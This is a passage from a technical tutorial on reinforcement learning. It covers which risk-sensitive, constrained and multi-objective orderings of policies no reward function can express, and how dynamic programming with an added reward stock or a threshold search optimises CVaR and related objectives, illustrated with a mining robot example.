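CVaR ranks 11 first, with the other three tied. The mean-variance objective with a penalty of 4 ranks 11 first, then 00, then 01 and 10 tied.

Now give each of the four possible histories any total reward we like, and let V be the expected total of a policy. The policies 00 and 11 between them use each history once, and so do 01 and 10. Whatever the rewards are, therefore,

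V(00) + V(11) = V(01) + V(10).

The CVaR ordering ties 00 with 01 and 10, but not with 11. Under this equation, 11 would have to tie with them too, so no reward gives the CVaR ordering. The mean-variance ordering ties 01 and 10 below 00 and puts 11 at the top. The equation would put 11 below all three, so no reward gives this ordering either.

No reward can express this ordering because it violates independence. Policies 00 and 01 do the same after heads and differ only after tails. Policies 10 and 11 differ in the same way, so under independence an agent that is indifferent between 00 and 01 must also be indifferent between 10 and 11. Under CVaR, however, taking 1 after tails helps only if the agent also takes 1 after heads, because otherwise the worst half of cases still yields nothing. Letting the reward depend on the full history would not help, because the reward after tails would have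 to depend on what the agent *would* have done after heads, which is not part of the history.

A reward can express the mean-variance ordering if the penalty on variance is below 2. The ordering is then 11 first, 01 and 10 next, and 00 last, and a reward equal to the payment produces it.

### Randomised policies

More orderings fail once the agent can randomise. Earlier, a sure 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2 had the same mean-variance score at a penalty of 1, but an even mixture of the two scored less. Suppose these are an agent's two actions, and it takes the risky one with probability p. Its mean return is p and its variance is 2p − p², so its score is

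p − (2p − p²) = p² − p.

Under any reward, a policy that takes the risky action with probability p has an expected total of (1 − p)V(safe) + pV(risky), which is linear in p. If a reward gives the two actions equal value, it therefore gives every mixture of them that value too.

The coin problem shows that a reward can match an ordering on the deterministic policies even when no reward matches it on all policies. With a penalty of 1.5, a reward equal to the number the agent takes ranks the four deterministic policies correctly. But an agent that ignores the coin and takes 1 with probability 1/6 scores about −0.04, which is worse than 00 at 0 and 11 at 1. No reward can rank this policy below both, because its expected reward always lies between theirs. For penalties of 1 or less, the score always rises with the probability of taking 1, so the same reward ranks all policies correctly in this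 problem.

The straight line depends on the agent making the choice only once. Suppose an agent without memory faces the same choice twice, and a history-dependent reward is 1 if the agent takes each action once and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected reward is 2p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and ½ when p is ½. This does not violate independence. Because the agent randomizes separately on each visit, its policy is not a mixture of "always the first action" and "always the second".

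### When the coin pays too

Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which the first random event also gives a reward of 0 or 1. With a coin flip, heads would give 0 and tails would give 1, and the total would be that reward plus what the agent takes.

| Policy | Return | Mean | Variance | Penalty 1 | Penalty 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 01 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
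| 10 | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

With a large enough penalty, policy 10 is best, which takes the opposite of what the coin paid. An agent must remember the coin's result to follow this policy. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom, which leads to Markov rewards, and say that adding information to the state solves it.

That is right for the best policy. A history-dependent reward even reproduces the whole ordering of the four policies at a penalty of 4. A reward of 2 for taking 1 after heads and −1 for taking 1 after tails gives policies 10, 11, 00 and 01 expected totals of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

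Randomised policies show that independence also fails. Suppose the agent takes 1 after heads, and after tails takes 1 with probability q. At a penalty of 4, its score is 1 − 1.5q + q², which is 1 when q = 0, 0.5 when q = 1, and about 0.44 when q = 0.75. No reward can rank the policy with q = 0.75 below both of the policies it mixes, however much information the state includes.

At a penalty of 1, no reward can express the ordering of even the four deterministic policies, because the effect of taking 1 after tails depends on what the agent does after heads. It lowers the score from 0.25 to 0 if the agent takes 0 after heads, and raises it from 1 to 1.25 if the agent takes 1 after heads. The same reversal occurs for every penalty between ⅔ and 2.

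A reward can express CVaR in this environment. The average over the worst half of outcomes equals the probability of taking 1 after heads, so a reward of 1 for doing that ranks every policy correctly, including the randomised ones. An objective that no reward can express in one environment may be easy to express in another.

### Constraints and several goals

A designer may want the highest expected profit, subject to a limit on expected harm. In such a *constrained* problem, any policy that respects the limit is better than any policy that breaks it. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which this rule violates independence, and the following numbers produce the same preference reversal. The limit here is that expected safety must be at least 0.

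| Lottery | Expected profit | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Even mixture of A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of B and C | 2 | 0 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But C is safe enough that a mixture of B and C stays within the limit, and that mixture earns more than the mixture of A and C.

These lotteries also violate continuity. C ranks between A and B, but adding even a tiny chance of B to A breaks the limit and makes the mixture worse than C. Bowling and colleagues make the same point, although their continuity example assumes a history is infeasible, while their independence example requires the same history to be feasible.

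Skalse and Abate consider rules that order policies using only the policies' expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ under k Markov rewards R₁, …, Rₖ. They prove that if a single Markov reward with the same discount gives the same ordering as such a rule, then so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ.

This follows because the expected return under any Markov reward is a linear function of how often a policy makes each transition, with later transitions given less weight because of discounting. The rule uses only J₁ to Jₖ, so if these all stay the same, the expected return under the single reward must stay the same too. Because all these returns are linear in the same transition counts, the single reward's return must be a weighted sum of J₁ to Jₖ, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare this result with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under that theorem, if a group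 and all its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member gets the same expected utility from both, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

Apart from degenerate cases, the theorem rules out a single Markov reward for constrained objectives and for several other common rules:

- ranking the goals in strict order of priority
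- maximising the expected return on whichever goal does worst
- counting how many goals reach a set threshold

Skalse and Abate attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that the best choice may depend on the rewards collected so far. But even with memory, no reward can express the worst-goal rule, which scores a policy by its lowest expected return on any goal. Suppose one policy has expected returns of 1 and 0 on two goals, and another has 0 and 1. Each scores 0, but an even mixture has ½ on both goals and scores ½. No expected utility ranks a mixture above both of its parts. A rule that instead took the smaller of the two totals in each *history* and then averaged would be the expectation of an ordinary utility function on histories, and it would give the mixture a score of 0.

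Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can express some tasks that one reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, considers tasks that divide a finite list of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. One reward with one threshold can separate the two groups exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies has the same discounted transition counts as a mixture of unacceptable ones. Several rewards can separate them exactly when no single unacceptable policy has the same counts as a mixture of acceptable ones.

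In the first coin problem, suppose only 01 and 10 are acceptable. Their even mixture is the same as the even mixture of 00 and 11, so a single threshold can't accept the first pair and reject both policies in the second. Two thresholds can, if they require the expected payment to be at least ½ and at most ½. But if the designer also wants to exclude the policy that takes 1 half the time whatever the coin shows, no number of thresholds is enough, because that policy is a mixture of 01 and 10 and so meets every threshold that they both meet.

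### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms for specifying objectives in reinforcement learning. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. They determine whether this holds for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

It matters whether a formalism applies a function before or after averaging. Applying an arbitrary function to each history's return and then averaging is as expressive as assigning arbitrary utilities to histories. The proof uses a Markov reward that gives every history a different return, so the function can recover the history from the return. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so this may not work in practice.

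Applying a function *after* averaging can order policies in ways that no utility function on histories can express. Suppose a designer wants action A to have a probability of at least ½ but does not care how far the probability exceeds ½. Choosing A for certain is then better than choosing B for certain, so A must have a higher utility than B. But choosing A for certain is also exactly as good as an even chance of A or B, so the two utilities must be equal.

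With a separate reward function for each transition, the expected returns together determine all the discounted transition counts. For policies without memory, these counts determine the lottery over histories, so a function of the expected returns can reproduce any numerical ranking of those lotteries, including the rankings by CVaR and mean-variance. This does not hold for policies with memory. The mining robot's two coin-tossing policies, for example, work each seam equally often on each day but differ in CVaR. Subramani and colleagues give only partial results for such policies.

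Some orderings of policies cannot be represented by any numerical score. Suppose an agent makes two choices. It ranks policies by the probability a of a good action in the first choice and breaks ties by the probability b of a good action in the second. For each value of a, the scores for different values of b would span an interval. Intervals for different values of a could not overlap, because a policy with a higher a always ranks higher. Each interval contains a fraction, so each value of a would need a different fraction. There are uncountably many values of a between 0 and 1 but only countably many fractions, so no such score exists.

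The comparison produces no overall winner among the practical methods. Subramani and colleagues name five that can each express an ordering the other four cannot:

- long-run average reward
- logical conditions on a history, such as "eventually reach the goal"
- reward machines, which give the reward a finite memory
- a function applied to one expected return
- rewards with an added term for how random the policy is

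Subramani and colleagues also doubt that the most expressive formalisms are practical to optimise. If an environment allows only finitely many histories, any ordering of lotteries over those histories that expected utility cannot represent must violate continuity or independence. The researchers therefore wonder how much there is to gain from the extra expressiveness, which depends on whether these violations are reasonable.

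Abel and Ho describe the same issue with terms from linguistics. They treat a reward as *syntax*, the form in which someone writes down a goal, and the resulting preference over policies as its *semantics*, or meaning. Two different rewards can then have the same meaning, as two sentences can. Their table of goal languages lists risk-sensitive, constrained and lexicographic objectives as more expressive than Markov reward. Whether this is true of risk-sensitive objectives depends on what counts as a Markov reward. The table's source for them, a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson, uses exponential utility. A Markov reward can express that utility for undiscounted totals if the discount may vary.

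### Valuing randomness itself

Many reinforcement learning algorithms reward an agent for varying its choices. They add a bonus of H/β at each choice, where H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the *entropy* of the action probabilities and β is a positive number. Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action, and ln 2, about 0.69, when it chooses evenly between two.

If two actions lead to equally good results, an entropy bonus makes choosing between them with equal probability strictly better than always choosing either one. No reward on histories can do this, because the expected reward of a random choice is the average of the expected rewards of its options. For the same reason, no such reward can express a preference for tossing a coin to decide which of two children gets a gift over simply giving it to either child. Subramani and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which an entropy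 penalty makes the random choice strictly worse.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, accepts that the bonus violates independence but argues that the axiom should apply only to *chance*, meaning randomness from the environment. When the agent makes its own random *choice*, it keeps the ability to do something else, which may be valuable.

Further conditions then determine how the agent behaves. The ratio of the probabilities of two actions must depend only on the difference between their values, and better actions must be more likely. An action's probability must also depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed, and improving an action must never make the whole set of options worse. With at least three possible actions, these conditions and the usual axioms for chance imply that the agent takes each action with probability proportional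 to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the action's value. The value of having the choice is

V = (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(a)),

which equals the average value of the actions plus the entropy bonus.

For example, let β = 1 and suppose the agent has one action worth 1. If it gains a second action worth 0, the formula makes it take the worse action 27 per cent of the time, and its average value falls to 0.73. With the bonus, the choice is worth 1.31, so the extra option no longer lowers the agent's value.

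But two actions each worth 0 are together worth 0.69 if the agent chooses between them at random, and 0 if a coin flip decides with the same probabilities. The histories and their probabilities are identical, so this preference depends on the source of the randomness. Pitis acknowledges that the condition about removing actions is strong and that much of the proof depends on it. The conditions are also less convincing when actions are similar. Adding an exact copy of one of the two actions raises the value from 0.69 to 1.10, though the agent can achieve nothing new.

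### Whether only the best policy matters

One could reply that an agent needs only the best policy, so the ordering of the others is irrelevant. Every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. In the first coin problem, a reward equal to what the agent takes makes 11 the best policy, and 11 is also best under both CVaR and the mean-variance objective.

The reply is strongest for these two objectives. Under both, a mixture is worth at most the average of its parts, so in a finite problem some deterministic policy with full memory is optimal. A history-dependent reward can make that policy the only optimum. When the goal is to maximise the worst of several expected returns, a reward cannot always single out an optimal policy, because the best policy may have to be a mixture, and any reward that makes a mixture optimal also makes its parts optimal.

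Even for CVaR and mean-variance, a designer generally has to know the best policy before writing such a reward. A reward of 1 for every action the policy would take merely restates the policy. Bowling and colleagues raise a related worry that if a goal is defined as behaviour, the agent only has to carry out a given policy and has little left to work out.

Training may also stop before it reaches the best policy. Suppose the mean-variance penalty is 4 and the agent starts with 00. If it first learns to take 1 after tails, its expected payment rises from 0 to 0.5 but its mean-variance score falls from 0 to −0.5. Changing the reward cannot remove this danger. Since V(00) + V(11) = V(01) + V(10), any reward that makes 11 better than 00 must also make 01 or 10 better than 00.

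The environment may also change so that the agent can no longer take 1 after tails. Only 00 and 10 then remain, and the mean-variance objective ranks 00 higher. But 10 is better under every reward that made 11 the only best policy, because any such reward must be higher for taking 1 after heads than for taking 0 after heads.

A reward that ranks the best policy first is therefore enough when the environment is fixed and the designer can find that policy. Otherwise, how the reward ranks the other policies also matters, though perhaps not for all of them. Subramani and colleagues compare whole orderings because this reveals the finest differences between formalisms, but a designer may not care how a reward ranks two terrible policies.

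### Reward models fitted to human comparisons

In reward learning, people compare examples of behaviour and a program fits a reward to their answers. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one example depends on the difference between the two examples' utilities. Skalse and Abate point out that most of these methods assume a Markov reward, which is the wrong model for many preferences. Letting the reward depend on the whole history removes that assumption, but policies are still ranked by their average reward. In the first coin problem, someone who compares single histories will prefer taking 1 to taking 0, whether they care about the mean, CVaR or mean minus four times the variance. A reward fitted to those answers will rank 01 above 00, which is wrong for the last two objectives. To reveal the difference, people would have to compare whole policies,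 for example by looking at many runs of each. The fitted model would also need to be something other than an expected reward.

When goals conflict, people may also be unable to say which of two examples is better. Programs often discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead let people label two examples as incomparable, and fit a separate utility for each goal. A driver's hesitation between a faster trip and a safer one is then evidence that speed and safety conflict. This approach makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more goals, no model that meets their requirements for handling clear preference, indifference and conflict can have a convex loss function, so a program that improves the fit step by step may settle on an answer that is not the best.

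## How to find the best policy for a risk-sensitive objective

The mining robot has only 6 deterministic policies over two days, even if its choices can depend on its full history. Over four days it has 1,806, and over six days more than 10 trillion, so scoring every policy is infeasible for a long task.

### Working backwards

*Dynamic programming* avoids most of this work by starting from the last step. It finds the best action in each state on the last day and records its value. It then does the same for the day before, assuming that the agent will act well afterwards, and continues back to the start. For the expected return, the calculation is

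Q_t(s, a) = E[r] + Σ p(s′) max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′).

Here Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at step t and acting optimally from then on, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. On the last day, the expected yield is 3 units of ore from the deep seam and 2 from the near one, so the calculation needs to keep only the deep seam. A 30-day task requires 60 of these values, two for each day.

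At each state, the method keeps only the continuation that looks best without considering what else could have happened or what the agent has already collected. For some objectives, this can discard a continuation that the optimal policy needs.

Suppose the robot has an even chance of receiving 10 units and going home, and otherwise works one seam for a day. The objective is CVaR over the worst half of cases. Considered alone, the near seam has a CVaR of 2 and the deep seam has a CVaR of 0, so dynamic programming chooses the near seam, and the whole plan is worth 2. If the robot works the deep seam instead, the worst half of cases is an equal mix of 0 and 6 units, so the whole plan is worth 3. CVaR violates independence, so the best choice at the mine depends on what the robot would have received if it had not been sent there.

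Ignoring past reward can cause a similar error. Under square-root utility, a robot on its last day prefers the near seam if it has no ore, but the deep one if it already has 6 units.

### The only two objectives that work

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) uses two-step problems to prove that dynamic programming can optimize an objective only if two changes never reverse its preference between two distributions of returns. The first is mixing each distribution with the same third one in the same proportion, and the second is adding the same amount to every return.

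Their main theorem shows that, for tasks with a finite number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives that dynamic programming optimises exactly in every such environment are expected return, exponential utility, and objectives that rank returns in the same way as one of these. An objective is continuous if a small change in the distribution of returns changes its value only slightly.

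The proof begins with the condition on mixtures. Together with continuity, it implies that the objective is an expected utility, E[f(G)], where G is the return. Let φ(h) be the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or h. Adding x to every payment must preserve this indifference, so

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives f″(x) = 4φ″(0)f′(x). The ratio of f″ to f′ is therefore constant, so f is a straight line or an exponential. These are also the functions of an undiscounted total that a Markov reward can express.

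*Distributional* algorithms store the whole distribution of returns for each state instead of its mean. The theorem also covers them, because they discard all but one action at each state. The theorem does not cover objectives that are not continuous. Working backwards still fails for quantiles, such as the median return, because they violate the condition on mixtures. But it can maximise an agent's worst possible return, which is not continuous because even a tiny chance of disaster changes it abruptly.

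Evaluating a given policy is easier than finding the best one, because the algorithm doesn't have to decide which actions to discard. Dynamic programming can calculate the variance of a policy's return exactly, and distributional methods can approximate its CVaR. Marthe and colleagues show that if an algorithm represents each return distribution by N equally weighted points, the average error in the quantiles is at most H²Δ/(2N), where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of a single reward. The error in CVaR can be up to 1/α times as large, where α is the fraction of worst outcomes that CVaR averages.

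### Exponential utility, step by step

Ronald Howard and James Matheson published the method for exponential utility in 1972. Let

U(X) = −(1/λ) ln E[exp(−λX)]

be the certainty equivalent of X. If the reward and the next state are independent once the agent has chosen an action, the recursion is

Q_t(s, a) = U(r) − (1/λ) ln Σ p(s′) exp(−λ max Q_{t+1}(s′, a′)).

With λ = ½ ln 2, as in the earlier example, a day in the near seam is worth 2 units and a day in the deep seam about 1.66, so the robot works the near seam every day. *Continuous-time Markov decision processes with exponential utility* (Zhang, 2016) uses an equivalent form without the logarithm, in which the exponential of each cost multiplies the value of what follows.

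If the return has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its certainty equivalent is μ − λσ²/2. Marthe and colleagues give λ the opposite sign, so their formula should be μ + λσ²/2, but they print μ + λσ².

Discounting complicates the method because it makes the agent less averse to later gambles. Its effective risk aversion at step t is λγ^t. (Marthe and colleagues write γ^−t, apparently by mistake, which would make the agent more cautious over time.) With a discount factor of 0.9 per day and the same λ, the robot works the near seam for four days and the deep seam from the fifth day on, although the mine has not changed. Zhang notes that with discounted costs and finitely many states and actions, a risk-neutral agent always has an optimal policy that does not depend on the date, but a risk-sensitive agent may not.

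### Adding the stock to the state

For other utility functions, the agent needs to know how much reward it has already collected. In 2011 Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott added a running total of this reward to the state to optimise CVaR. Later papers call this total the *stock*.

The table gives the robot's expected square-root utility for the two-day total, depending on its stock after the first day.

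| Stock after day one | Near seam on day two | Deep seam on day two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 2.83 | 2.96 |

Starting with the near seam leaves a stock of 2, and the best continuation is worth 2.12. Starting with the deep seam leaves a stock of 0 or 6 with equal probability, and the best continuations average 2.19. The best policy is therefore to start with the deep seam, then work it again after a find or switch to the near seam after a failure. If the state left out the stock, dynamic programming would choose the near seam for the second day in every case and reach only 2.12.

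The stock has far fewer possible values than the full history. After 30 days, the robot can have 90 different totals but about 200 trillion different histories. Tracking the stock still enlarges the state, and the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) notes that algorithms with an enlarged state typically need more computation.

With a discount factor γ, the stock changes from c to (c + r)/γ after each reward r. If γ is 0.9, for example, 6 units received today become a stock of about 6.67 tomorrow, because tomorrow's rewards are worth less than today's. Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards, so the agent can add the two.

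### CVaR as a search over a threshold

CVaR is not an expected utility, so adding the stock is not enough by itself. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed that it can be written as a maximum over a threshold b:

CVaR(G) = max over b of { b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/α }.

The expectation is the average amount by which the return falls short of b, counting zero when the return is at least b. The best threshold is the highest return among the worst fraction α of cases.

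For each fixed b, finding the best policy means minimising the expected shortfall. This is an ordinary expected utility problem, which dynamic programming can solve once the state includes the stock. We then try different values of b and keep the best result.

In the example where the robot may go home with 10 units, α is ½. At b = 2, the near seam scores 2 − 0 = 2 and the deep seam scores 2 − (¼ × 2)/½ = 1. At b = 6, the near seam scores 6 − (½ × 4)/½ = 2 and the deep seam scores 6 − (¼ × 6)/½ = 3. No threshold gives either seam a score above 3, so the search correctly chooses the deep seam.

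Each threshold gives a different reward, and the search finds one for which the best policy also has the highest CVaR. That reward may still put other policies in the wrong order, so this is consistent with the earlier result that no reward can express the CVaR ordering of policies.

The threshold also commits the agent to its plan. When the robot reaches the mine, it still minimises its shortfall below 6 and digs deep. If it calculated a new CVaR there, it would switch to the near seam, the kind of dynamic inconsistency discussed earlier. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis, 2026) describes the stock as carrying the commitment a trader made at the start.

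Similar searches work for other objectives. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) optimises a quantile of the return by minimising the probability of ending at or below a target. It includes the remaining target in the state. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) tracks the accumulated cost for each value of a parameter that plays the role of b.

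Learning from simulated runs is harder for CVaR than for the mean, because only the worst runs contribute. Cherrat and colleagues show that their bound on the sampling error for CVaR at 5 per cent equals the bound for an ordinary average over one twentieth as many runs.

### Distributional dynamic programming

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the stock with algorithms that track the whole distribution of returns. At each step, the agent chooses the action with the best distribution of stock plus future return.

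Over a finite horizon, the method needs two conditions. *Indifference to mixtures* means that if one set of distributions is at least as good as another in every state, it remains at least as good when the state is random. *Indifference to γ* means that multiplying all returns by the discount factor γ never reverses a preference. If either condition fails, there is an environment in which choosing the action that looks best at each step gives a suboptimal policy. Past reward no longer causes a problem, because the agent can see it in the stock.

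The proofs for discounted tasks that never end also assume *Lipschitz continuity*, meaning the value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the distribution. Every expected utility is indifferent to mixtures, but the other conditions exclude some utility functions. In the table, x is the stock plus the future return.

| Utility of x | Finite, no discount | Finite, with discount | Infinite, with discount |
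|---|---|---|---|
| x, −\|x\| or min(x, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −x², or 1 if x is above 0 and otherwise 0 | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| −exp(−λx) | Yes | Not in general | No guarantee |

The search for the best CVaR uses min(x, 0), with −b as the initial stock.

For most of these objectives, ordinary dynamic programming would also work if the state included the stock and the reward were based on the change in utility. Over a finite horizon without discounting, the distributional method can also optimise an objective that ordinary dynamic programming cannot, one that treats every policy with any chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable. Like the preference of the contestant who valued only a guaranteed prize, this one fits no utility function, but mixing never reverses it.

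The method cannot make the return match a chosen distribution, such as an even chance of 0 or 1. A sure 0 and a sure 1 are equally far from this target, but an even mixture of them matches it exactly, so the objective is not indifferent to mixtures. *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) instead gradually adjusts the whole policy to bring the distribution of the return closer to such a target.

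### Experiments with requested returns

Pires and colleagues built DηN, a neural network agent that takes the state and the stock as inputs and predicts the distribution of returns for each action. In one experiment, it moved around a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, and tried to bring its discounted return as close as possible to a target. The researchers set the target by changing the initial stock, so they could use the same trained agent for every target. For targets of 7, 3 and −8, its average returns over 30 training runs were 6.95, 3.00 and −7.87. Its average error was at most 0.15 for all eight targets.

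On another grid, the agent maximised CVaR. One exit was safe, while the other gave a higher average reward but lay behind squares with random penalties. The agent usually took the safe exit when α was small and chose the risky one more often as α increased. Sometimes it reached neither. Prediction errors could make all actions look equally good, so it moved at random while the discount made its negative stock more negative at every step, until no future reward could make up for it.

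A test of risk-seeking behaviour shows how the agent used its stock. The objective was the average over the *best* fraction of cases, and the riskiest path offered three independent 50 per cent chances of a reward. An agent that followed this path regardless of earlier results would get nothing 12.5 per cent of the time. When the fraction was 1 per cent, DηN got nothing only about 3 per cent of the time. After an early failure made the highest returns impossible, all its actions were equally good under the objective, so it moved at random and often reached squares with a guaranteed reward.

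Finally, the researchers trained DηN to produce a requested score difference in the video game Pong, with later points discounted.

| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Pires and colleagues suspect that the agent missed the target of 4 because its training data contained too few returns that high. They also had to replace the stocks in the recorded games with random ones so that the agent would learn from a wide range of values. They limited each game to 25 seconds, by which time discounting had reduced the value of a point to about 0.32. The experiments show that one network can pursue many targets, but they do not test the method on long tasks.

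### Discounted tasks that never end

Pires and colleagues leave open exactly which objectives their method can optimise when a discounted task never ends. They prove that any objective that is indifferent to mixtures and Lipschitz continuous is an expected utility. But they do not know whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, so other objectives might work.

Some form of continuity seems necessary. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 and finish, or wait and face the same choice again. Its utility is 1 if its discounted return is above zero and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step never lowers the utility the agent can still achieve, because it can take the reward later. A policy of always waiting therefore looks optimal at every step, but its utility is 0 because the agent never takes the reward.

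*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) removes the condition on discounting for tasks of known, finite length. Its policies depend on the time step as well as the state and the stock, so the agent can always convert its current position back into the units of the original objective. This allows exponential utility with discounting, and discounts that do not shrink by the same factor at each step.

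Over an infinite horizon, an agent with a smooth, strictly increasing utility provably becomes nearly risk-neutral, because the remaining discounted rewards eventually become so small that the utility curve is almost straight over their range. Under exponential utility, switching to the best risk-neutral policy at step T loses at most λΔ²D²/8, where Δ is the range of a single reward and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T on. For the robot with λ = ½ ln 2 and a discount of 0.9, this is about 0.004 units of ore after 50 days. The actual loss can be smaller, and this robot would lose nothing by switching after four days. An agent that maximises CVaR can instead become indifferent to later rewards once its stock guarantees a total above the threshold.

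*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the stock in problems that limit the expected utility of other quantities, such as costs. The method performed well in experiments, but the paper leaves open what optimality guarantees it can have.

### Applying a risk measure afresh at each step

Another approach works backwards from the last day and needs neither the stock nor the search over thresholds. For the last day, the agent calculates the CVaR of each action and records the best value. For the day before, it adds that value to each possible reward and calculates the CVaR of the result, and so on back to the start. The agent then never has a reason to abandon its plan, but it pursues a different objective. The table compares the two methods for the mining robot, using the worst half of cases.

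| Policy | CVaR of the two-day total | CVaR applied each day |
|---|---|---|
| Near on both days | 4 | 4 |
| Deep on both days | 3 | 0 |
| Near, then deep | 2 | 2 |

Digging deep on both days is better than "near, then deep" if the robot applies CVaR to the total, but worse if it applies CVaR each day. In the daily calculation, a second day in the deep seam is worth 0, so the first day leads to a value of 6 or 0, and the worst half is 0. For this policy, the daily calculation in effect averages over the worst half of the worst half, or a quarter of the cases.

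The difference grows with the number of steps. Cherrat and colleagues consider a trader whose total error is the sum of N independent errors, each with a mean of zero and a variance of σ²/N. The variance of the total is σ² whatever N is. If the errors are normally distributed, the 5 per cent CVaR of the total is about −2.06σ. Applying CVaR at every step gives −2.06σ√N, so the apparent risk depends on how often the trader recalculates it, and is ten times as large when N is 100.

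Exponential utility avoids this problem because its certainty equivalent is the same whether the agent calculates it step by step or all at once. Cherrat and colleagues cite a theorem by Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer that, under standard conditions, exponential certainty equivalents are the only risk measures that depend only on the probability distribution of outcomes and remain consistent over time. These include the mean and the worst case as limits.

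Some distributional algorithms learn the distribution of future returns and, at each state, choose the action whose future return has the best CVaR. Cherrat and colleagues point out that the resulting policy optimises neither the CVaR of the total return nor, in general, any other stated objective. Even so, according to Marthe and colleagues, choosing actions this way has sometimes led to faster learning and a higher *expected* return, perhaps because it changes how the agent explores.
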